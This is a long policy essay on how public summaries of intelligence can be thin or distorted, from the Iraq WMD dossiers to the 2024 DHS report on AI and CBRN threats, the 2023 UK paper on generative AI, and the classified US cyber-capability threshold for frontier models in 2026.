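The official in charge told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name would go on the paper. He called the change purely stylistic and thought the heading "key judgments" would make it clear that the statements under it were judgements. The committee pointed to a 1998 white paper on Iraq that used "we" only once but still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

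The drafters had a security reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. If Iraq learned that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could use rockets as a cover story. This is a weak defence, because the white paper did mention that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, which could have given Iraq its cover story anyway. Leaving out the names kept the public from learning that the doubters included the government's nuclear experts.

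According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes all made the danger seem greater. He was nearly right, but the drafters added one "probably" to the list of chemical agents Iraq was making. A committee aide told reporters that neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had inserted the phrase about the homeland.

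### The British dossier and the Butler review

The British government published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials that agrees intelligence assessments for ministers, took responsibility for the text. In March 2002 the JIC had told ministers that intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy", but the dossier included no comparable warning.

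After the war, a committee under Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, compared the dossier with the secret assessments and reported in July 2004. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Stinson, 2004) recounts that the committee found no evidence that officials had deliberately distorted the assessments, but criticised them for failing to explain the limits of the intelligence. It also singled out the claim that Iraq could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Analysts had understood the underlying report to be about moving battlefield munitions from forward stores to military units. The drafters omitted that context, so readers could think the claim covered long-range missiles.

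Butler's committee also thought that making the JIC's authorship public was a mistake, because the JIC's name led people to rely on the intelligence more than was justified. Tony Blair, then prime minister, accepted that the evidence was less certain than the government had stated.

### Thin summaries and distorted ones

A summary is thin if it lacks some of the six layers, and distorted if a layer that remains has changed. The rail tearline is thin, but it would have been distorted if the writer had dropped "likely" and told companies that criminals will forge tickets on a large scale.

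A summary that omits a lot can easily become misleading. The drafters of the Iraq white paper left out the estimate's section on when Saddam Hussein might use his weapons, because they had low confidence in it and did not want to reveal to him what they thought he was thinking. This omission alone would have left the public less informed but not misled. But the analysts had also written that Iraq would attempt biological attacks on the United States if it feared an imminent or unavoidable attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The white paper mentioned possible use against the homeland but left out these conditions, which made a last resort look like a constant threat.

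Readers can usually tell that a summary is thin by checking which layers are missing, but they need the original to detect distortion, and without it they may trust that the withheld material supports what they read. The dossier had explained that the need to protect sources limited the detail it could include. Butler's committee thought that the dossier's language may have left readers believing that fuller and firmer intelligence lay behind it. Sir Richard Dearlove, who headed Britain's Secret Intelligence Service in 2002, replied that this was easy to write afterwards. He told a later inquiry that the dossier reflected what his service believed at the time. But *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of that inquiry's report, also records his admission that he had long worried about the dossier because the intelligence did not provide a very substantive picture.

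### How a summary can be short and faithful

Lack of space does not explain the faults in the white paper. The admission about chemical stocks would have taken up less than a line, and the estimate's authors had recorded the Energy Department's dissent in a single sentence. A summary of one page can be faithful to a long assessment if it meets these conditions:

- Each conclusion keeps its original likelihood and confidence, and anything the analysts made it depend on.
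- The writer reports serious dissent and describes the dissenters' expertise, even if security prevents naming their agency.
- The writer describes the kinds of evidence behind the main judgements, with their strengths and weaknesses.
- The writer adds no claim that is missing from the original, and tells readers what kinds of material they are not seeing.
- The analysts approve the final wording, and ministers make their case for a policy in a separate document.

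Governments have already adopted some of these practices. In the UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), ministers promised to separate their own case from the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC)'s assessment in any future publication. JIC assessments now include a box describing the intelligence behind them, and if members cannot agree, the chairman records the dissent in the document itself. Both changes apply to secret assessments, but they provide most of the wording a public summary needs.

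Some caveats are themselves sensitive. If an agency admits that it knows little about a group's laboratory, the group learns that its concealment is working. The agency can instead publish a low-confidence rating without saying what it doesn't know. Readers learn less than they would from a full explanation, but the public judgement is no stronger or weaker than the classified one.

A faithful summary of a bad assessment will still be wrong. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports the Senate committee's finding that the estimate's judgements on Iraq's weapons were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. Analysts introduced some of the overstatement when they summarised their own work. The secret key judgements already stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and a CIA analyst told Senate staff that one of the caveats from the body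 of the estimate should have been in that sentence. A State Department analyst said that with more time the key judgements could have better matched the rest of the document, and that many readers read only the key judgements.

Someone with access to the original assessment therefore has to check the summary against it, and check the assessment against its sources. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) makes such checks easier by requiring analysts to keep a fully referenced copy that links each judgement to the main evidence for and against it. The Senate committee had to do much of this work after the war had begun. Its staff spent a year on the review, interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents through supplementary requests.

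## Two published assessments read closely: the US CBRN report and the UK paper on generative AI

The Senate committee could compare the Iraq white paper with the secret estimate behind it, but outsiders cannot do the same for the 2024 DHS report on AI and CBRN threats or the UK government's 2023 paper on generative AI. They can still check which levels of detail each document contains. The official responsible for the US report also discussed it in several interviews, which may help explain why some levels are missing.

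### How the American report reached the public

President Biden commissioned the report in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order, published on GovInfo, gave DHS 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and how AI could help to counter them. DHS had to consult AI laboratories, academics and independent model testers, then send the president an assessment of which types of AI model might present CBRN risks, with recommendations for regulating or overseeing them.

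The order did not require DHS to publish any of this. In another section, Biden told the Treasury to issue a "public report" on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, so the drafters evidently specified publication when they wanted it.

On 29 April 2024 DHS announced that it had submitted the report, but it gave the public only a fact sheet. In its news release, DHS (2024) directed people who wanted to read the report to a page headed "FACT SHEET". Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* nevertheless described the report as released, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives 29 April as the date of issue. Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, wrote more exactly that DHS had made public "selected excerpts".

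Mary Ellen Callahan led DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which wrote the report. She said in a May interview with FedScoop (*DHS official*) that the president's advisers had recommended publishing it, and DHS did so in June. The government technology site MeriTalk reports that the 24-page document came out on Friday 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) dates its release to Monday 24 June. Before then, only the fact sheet was public, so readers relying on coverage from April may not know that the report was published.

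The June document seems to be the report the president received. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) calls it the full report, and Axios' *DHS* (2024) identifies it as the one that reached the White House in April. Neither outlet mentions redactions or a classified annex. The secret document Callahan has mentioned is a separate Energy Department report on nuclear threats. If DHS did publish its whole report, its writers either left the missing layers out from the start or never had them.

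### What the longer report added

Reporters who had only the fact sheet could pass on a few broad findings. AI might make it easier for hostile people to plan and carry out CBRN attacks. Gaps in US biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. AI developers were testing their models in different ways, so DHS wanted companies, officials and academics to keep working together.

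The June report contained more about how an attack might happen. According to Nextgov, DHS considered laboratory access a remaining obstacle, but warned that attackers might get round it by using "cloud labs", which carry out experiments for remote customers. An attacker might use these labs to make parts of a weapon anonymously.

According to Axios, DHS also reported that some chemical and biological AI models had high failure rates, relied on questionable data and produced confabulations (false results that look real). DHS expected the models to become more accurate with further development. Until then, an attacker using one would still have to test its suggestions in a laboratory.

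Most of the new material that the press described consisted of recommendations:

- The government should set criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that developers could use for training.
- Suppliers of high-risk tools and services should check who their customers are.
- Developers should protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and should follow "granular release practices" when they publish weights or source code.
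- Biological laboratories should consider making one official responsible for guarding the point at which a digital design becomes a physical object.
- People who report a danger should have a "safe harbor". Callahan explained in an interview with Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that this could protect someone from prosecution after they had created a new threat by accident.
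- Federal agencies should include AI-related CBRN threats in the intelligence they routinely share with one another and with state and local officials.

The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to put them into practice through existing coordination groups. The order that commissioned the report is now defunct, according to the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

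### Expertise, classification rules and training

DHS found that AI developers had "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN expertise". Callahan explained on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that some companies had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary safety and security teams, and some asked the government to examine their work. She thought they all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how".

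A company without specialists can overestimate or underestimate the danger its model poses. Its testers may be alarmed when the model repeats something from a textbook, or reassured by an answer that looks incomplete to them but would be enough for a trained chemist. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider comparing their safety reports might not realise that the difference came from the testers' expertise.

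FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* quotes one of two DHS proposals that bear directly on secrecy, a call for "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and CBRN. Suppose one agency considers a set of test questions classified and another considers it merely sensitive. An official who wants to give the questions to a developer must either follow the stricter agency or wait for the two to agree. Common guidance could help a developer predict which of its own questions and results an agency might treat as secret, though it would not release any findings.

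The other proposal was to train model evaluators and red teams (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) in CBRN threats. The course would cover specific high-risk materials and ways of spreading them, and participants would need a background check or a security clearance. Governments are reluctant to print this kind of scenario detail, and DHS wanted to teach it to a restricted group instead. Because a background check could be enough, some of the material would presumably be sensitive but unclassified, and companies could send people without a clearance.

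Callahan wanted developers to keep testing their own models, with better tools. On the Washington AI Network podcast, she recommended that federal specialists work with the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, to turn what they knew into unclassified guidance without a "specific recipe". She had seen broad rules fail in the early 2000s, when she worked with companies on internet advertising. Each company applied the voluntary rules differently, and the result was a race to the bottom.

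DHS also recommended that the government create standards for evaluating large language models, including lines of questioning and "thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses". Such standards would have given developers almost exactly what they needed. But FedScoop could not tell from the report what the recommendation would involve, so DHS seems to have identified the need for test questions and thresholds without supplying any.

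### What Callahan disclosed in interviews

Callahan's most useful statement for developers came on the podcast on 1 July 2024, when she said her office had found that "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". FedScoop, Nextgov, Axios and MeriTalk did not mention this finding in their accounts of the report. Two months earlier, the headline on Barr's article had said that AI technologies make it easier for bad actors to "conceptualize and conduct" such attacks. DHS had written only that AI "may create novel risks" of this kind.

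The finding is compatible with the report, because Callahan expected AI to lower barriers for everyone and wanted standards in place before it did. But a company deciding in mid-2024 how far to restrict a model needed to know whether officials were describing a present or a future danger, and it could not tell from the quoted findings.

In May she told FedScoop that people compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. The help was mostly limited to the screen, and she thought applying it in real life was probably a "three-to-five-year risk". She told Nover that working on the subject had left her "more sanguine", partly because making a weapon remained hard. Georgia Tech's *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America’s Worst Day*, an account of her September 2024 visit, says that AI was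 not advanced enough to help the average person build weapons of mass destruction.

In these interviews she cited no experiment, past plot or baseline to support her judgements. The description of the attacker also matters, because a model could be useless to the average person and still help a biology graduate. When Anthropic adopted its stricter protections, it had in mind people with a basic scientific or technical education, who are more worrying users than the average person.

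### The UK paper and its sources

The UK paper is six pages long. The government published it on 26 October 2023 as Annex B to a discussion paper on frontier AI, a week before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Annex A was a Government Office for Science study of risks from future systems. The web page for Annex B is marked as updated in April 2025, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a newer assessment, but its judgements are still those of 2023.

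Officials and journalists have described the UK paper's sources in different ways. In a speech on the day of publication, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the government was taking the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, "including an assessment by the UK intelligence communities". The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, used the more modest phrase "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". The paper itself, Annex B, lists its sources as existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open material. The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* described the paper as based partly on declassified information from intelligence agencies.

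None of these accounts identifies what the government declassified. Sunak's words suggest that the intelligence agencies wrote an assessment and the government released it. But the paper's description of itself would equally fit a new document, written for the public, that drew some judgements from secret ones. Officials might have declassified a whole assessment, a few sentences or a single probability. The paper does not mark which statements came from intelligence, so a developer can say that intelligence informed the paper as a whole, but not that it supports any particular sentence.

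Other British publications show that Annex B could have been more open about its authorship, and that some of its content did not need secret sources. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* also combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, but it identifies its assessors as part of the Centre, whereas Annex B is anonymous. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, an openly published study by Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, drew on consultation with more than 50 experts and found that generative AI could amplify digital, physical and political security risks, the same three headings that Annex B uses. Some of those experts worked in government, however, so the study's agreement with Annex B is not fully independent confirmation.

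### What the UK assessors judged

The UK paper covers only the main risks up to 2025 and excludes military uses of AI. It describes progress as rapid and reports that experts do not agree on how to measure and compare models. Its time limit is imprecise. One passage refers to "the next 18 months", which would run from publication to April 2025, but "to 2025" could mean 14 months if it ends at the start of that year or 26 months if it ends in December.

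They stated many of their judgements on the probability yardstick. The table gives some examples.

| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Term used | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI will let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Dependence on physical supply chains will still hinder the use of AI for sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
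| Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI will speed up the development of some related technologies, such as biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

The three-sentence passage on chemical, biological and radiological weapons has no such term. According to the passage, violent non-state groups can use generative AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including attacks with these weapons. Leading AI firms were building safeguards, but some worked better than others. Attackers would still face other barriers, such as acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, but these barriers had been falling and AI "could accelerate this trend".

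The UK paper omits nuclear weapons without explaining why. It also gives no evidence that the barriers have been falling, and does not say which have fallen, how fast or for whom.

The judgement about supply chains comes closest to a probability for weapons, but it is of limited use in a risk calculation. The assessors were almost certain that the obstacle would remain, and did not say how large it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year try to make a weapon, half of them get a workable plan from an AI model, and half of those that make the weapon use it effectively. If supply problems still let one group in 20 make the weapon, the expected number of attacks is

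10 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125 a year,

or one every eight years. If they let only one in 1,000 do so, the figure is 0.0025, or one attack every 400 years. Supply chains are an impediment in both cases, so the published judgement is true of both.

When an assessment gives no probability, readers may supply their own. In its section on cyberattacks, the UK paper says that people can use generative AI to make intrusions faster, more effective and larger in scale. The BBC reported that this was "likely" by 2025. Elsewhere, the paper calls digital risks the "most likely" to appear, but this only ranks them above other risks.

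The assessors could have given more of their reasoning without revealing any intelligence. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told the BBC that cybercriminals had found it hard to imitate the tone of official correspondence, and that AI could help them do it. His remark explains how AI could make tailored phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim) more effective. Annex B mentions such phishing but does not explain why criminals had needed help with it.

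Sunak described the published papers as a "stark warning". Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, thought they moderated some of the fervour about futuristic threats and exposed a gap between the political and technical positions.

### The two documents compared

The table compares the two documents on each of the six layers of depth. The American column is based on press accounts of the June report and, where stated, on Callahan's interviews.

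| Layer | DHS report, June 2024 | Annex B, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | AI may make it easier to plan and carry out CBRN attacks, especially chemical and biological ones | AI can help non-state groups assemble knowledge for attacks, including with chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Likelihood and confidence | No probability or confidence rating quoted. In interviews, Callahan said that AI had not yet made such threats easier to create and that physical production was probably a three-to-five-year risk | Probability terms for many judgements, but none for the weapons passage; no confidence ratings |
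| Evidence | Consultations with AI developers, academics and others; some models have high failure rates | A list of the types of source used, but no references for individual judgements |
| Reasoning | AI widens access to information while security rules have gaps; cloud labs could get round the need for a laboratory | Knowledge is only one barrier; others persist but are falling |
| Scenario detail | Remote production through a cloud lab | A type of attacker and three kinds of barrier |
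| Threshold | None quoted; a recommendation that the government create some | None |

The DHS report is more useful on routes to an attack and on policy, while the UK paper handles probability more carefully. Both documents devote much more space to conclusions than to evidence.

### Building a scenario, a test and a threshold

A developer who has both documents and wants to test a new model needs a misuse scenario, a test item and a threshold.

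DHS's warning about cloud labs outlines a scenario in which someone without a laboratory uses a model to choose a design and write instructions for a remote laboratory. But DHS's "malicious actors" could be amateurs or a state-backed team, and the developer does not know how thoroughly cloud labs check their customers. Annex B describes a type of attacker, a violent non-state group, and gives some reasons why such a group might fail. The developer can combine the two into a scenario where a terrorist group that lacks equipment and practical skill turns to a cloud lab for both. That would be reasonable to test, but the developer would have constructed the scenario itself, and neither government has published a probability for it.

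The developer can get a topic for a test from the same material, but not the test itself. Annex B lists tacit knowledge as a barrier, so the developer might describe a beginner's failed attempt to grow harmless bacteria and ask the model what went wrong. For the cloud lab, it might ask the model to turn a published method for making a harmless protein into an order that a remote laboratory could carry out. Both tests are safe proxies for dangerous work, but the developer would not know whether they measure the skills that real plotters lacked. If past groups failed because nobody would sell them materials, a model could get a perfect score without making the next group any more likely to succeed.

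The threshold is the hardest part because the documents contain no starting point for it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the thresholds companies were using at the time. Anthropic and Google asked whether a model could help non-experts obtain or produce CBRN weapons and deploy them, and Google also considered help to experts. OpenAI had a series of levels, the lowest for models that gave quicker access to openly available information and higher ones for models that could help create threats or even automate a whole attack.

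A developer could try to place the government findings on OpenAI's scale. A model that assembles the knowledge Annex B describes belongs at the lowest level if that knowledge is already public, and higher up if it includes tacit knowledge. Annex B does not specify which. DHS's finding that AI lowers barriers to entry could fit almost any level.

A numerical score would be no easier to interpret. Suppose novices with internet search solve 30% of the bacteria problems and novices with the model solve 60%, a twofold uplift. That would be below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic chose for its own planning trial, but above a threshold of 1.5 times. Neither document gives the developer a reason to prefer one threshold over the other.

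### Which gaps secrecy explains

Secrecy best explains why the American report covers nuclear and radiological weapons so thinly. Callahan told FedScoop that research on them is often on closed networks and may be classified, and that her office had left the question to the Energy Department's classified report, which was still unfinished in May 2024. Her other reason for starting with chemistry and biology was that far more information about them was on the open internet, where developers could collect it to train models.

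Secrecy may also explain why DHS did not publish a ranking of threats. When Nover asked which type of weapon worried her most, Callahan replied that she didn't want to "give away too many secrets". Such a ranking could be an attention hazard. The need to protect sources could explain why the UK paper cites no intelligence reports.

Secrecy does not explain why the UK paper on generative AI cites no open research. The paper drew on "existing and novel research", and secrecy law does not prevent anyone from citing a published study. Its companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, has footnotes, so the format allowed references too. The omission may follow the habits of intelligence writing, in which short papers for ministers carry few references. The government could still publish a list of the open sources without exposing anyone.

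Other gaps result from decisions about scope. The UK paper states that it excludes military risks, so the absence of any discussion of states' use of AI in weapons programmes should not reassure a developer. DHS gave little attention to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Callahan told Nover that open models were not the focus of the report and that she was more concerned about the data that models contained. This is a serious omission for a company deciding whether to release its weights, and a security clearance would not necessarily provide the missing analysis.

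Haste may have played a part in both countries. DHS had 180 days to consult every major language model developer, foreign allies, trade associations and academics, and to circulate its findings repeatedly among other agencies. That deadline left little time for new experiments, and repeated review by many agencies tends to produce wording broad enough for all of them to accept. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that her office was at risk of closure while it did this work. The UK paper came out a week before a summit, but it is not known how long the work took.

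The American report, at least, probably lacks thresholds because the government had no suitable set, since DHS recommended creating them. Thin evidence may also explain why the British passage on weapons gives no probability. The paper publishes ratings on hacking and on terrorists' supply chains, and a rating on weapons knowledge need not have exposed a source. The assessors may have feared that a high rating would encourage attackers, but they may equally have had too little evidence to choose one. If the evidence was too thin, a developer with full access to the secret material would have found no firmer answer there.

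## When the threshold itself is classified: US testing of frontier models since June 2026

In 2024 DHS recommended that the government create thresholds for dangerous model behaviour. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set one for hacking ability, and they have kept it secret. Developers were used to governments withholding findings, but a secret threshold is harder for them to plan around.

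A government can classify a factual finding, such as "this model can take over a company's computer network". It can also classify the criterion it has chosen for judging such findings, such as "a model needs special handling once it can do so in half its attempts".

A developer can often reproduce a classified finding about its model, because it has the model and can build a practice network to test it on. If the finding is correct, the developer's own tests should give a similar result. But experiments can't show what threshold officials set. Suppose the model takes over the practice network in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40%. It needs special handling if the threshold is 25%, but not if it is 50%. Even if the developer ran 2,000 more attempts and established that the true rate is 41%, it still wouldn't know whether the model needs special handling.

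An agency can also lower a secret threshold without alerting developers that never knew the old one. But a threshold has one advantage over a finding, because officials can tell a company that its model is covered without exposing an informant. The harm from a secret threshold therefore depends on how early and how reliably officials answer when developers ask.

### Section 3 of the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination and must consult the national cyber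 director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

In the order, "such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold, deciding that a particular model exceeds it, or both. The agencies must share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not state who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd took this to be the NSA director's decision in a letter to two White House officials (Budd 2026). The order also does not guarantee that anyone outside government will learn the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that developers and researchers will see it only "as appropriate".

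Section 3 also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to the "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than public release, although several press accounts describe them as coming before public release. If a company plans to give partners a model on 1 February and release it to the public on 1 March, the government's access could start on 2 January. A developer that can't predict whether its model will be covered must set aside this time for every strong model or risk a delay.

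Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

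### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would apparently go on testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

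Much of what CAISI learned was probably already private before it was ordered to stop publishing evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May, stated that the centre had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased, but did not claim that all had been published. The Congressional Research Service adds that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Some accounts therefore exaggerate what the public lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, stated that CAISI had already published more than 40.

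It did publish several reports on Chinese models. Budd cites two on DeepSeek models, and a third is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

CAISI still published some findings after June. On 8 July it finished testing a Chinese model that anyone can download, and published its conclusions in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026). Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Officials may have exempted Chinese models because reports on them reveal no American company's secrets, or they may have relaxed the instruction.

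Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, asked on 26 June that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August to complain that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (Khanna (2026)). The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish such results "as appropriate", the same phrase Trump later used in the order.

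The government had also removed the web page announcing CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The page disappeared soon after 5 May, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

### The unpublished framework

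On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified, so policymakers had expected to read the framework. The official replied that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

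The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging by press leaks, the framework did not seem to address many of the main AI safety concerns.

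Axios also could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. If AISI is not one, American developers may not be able to give it their most capable models when the selected partners get them. In October, the unanswered questions listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still included sharing with foreign governments and which models the framework covers.

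### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. Its requests included records on GOLD EAGLE, which the White House had set up under the same order as a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records.

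Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it wanted the procedure surrounding the threshold, a procedure it believed to be unclassified, and was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the threshold itself. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argued that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

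The first result was 132 pages from the White House science office, almost all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two senior officials who took part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the government had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, written on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

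| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs about which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

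The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. Someone may have classified the framework afterwards, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who went through it would have needed security clearances, and press accounts of the meeting don't mention any. In its letter, the government also warns of "grave damage" to national security, which falls between the legal standards for Secret and Top Secret.

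The government also said it could not separate out any part of the records for release, which is a strong claim about a seven-page framework whose main purposes the president had already published in the order.

The index still shows that the messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the date on the framework. The government describes them as concerning access to "a covered model", so officials were apparently arranging early access to such a model well before the deadline for setting the threshold. Either they had set the threshold early, or they were using the label without one, or whoever compiled the index applied the label later. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

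### The testing centre in November

In a story carried by ABC News on 8 November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently wanted the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

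The centre was poorly placed to resist pressure. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in April, according to Khanna, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST, its parent institute, has run it as acting director since then. Now that publication has stopped, outsiders can't compare the centre's findings with their own tests, so political interference is harder to detect.

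The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks.

### Whether the scheme is voluntary

The threshold's secrecy matters more if developers cannot safely ignore it, as the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The progressive think tank bases its case largely on what happened to two companies in June.

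On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide. The group also says the government had never before used its export control authority to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. While they were in force, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It released the model widely on 9 July.

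The administration can reply that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and that the restrictions lasted only 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reports that Cairncross has also argued publicly against overregulation and for closer work with industry.

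But the order's disclaimer covers only section 3, so it does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against a company that stays out of the framework. The June episodes show that a developer may face serious consequences if it misjudges what officials will tolerate. They do not show where the threshold is, since no source connects either decision to it.

### One agency with no outside check

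The order can be read as having the NSA director both set the standard and apply it. An agency with both jobs can adjust the threshold to suit the model it is assessing. If two equally capable models got different results, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was a technical difference or favouritism. Protect Democracy fears such favouritism in the choice of trusted partners.

The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. It gathers foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computers, so a model that hacks well would be useful to it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore has reason both to seek early access to a powerful model and to worry about its release.

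The best argument for giving the NSA this role is its expertise. Few organisations know as much about which hacking skills would defeat a well-defended network and which would only attract press coverage. Budd wants CAISI to publish its work, but he too calls the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class". The director must also consult other officials, though the order does not require them to agree.

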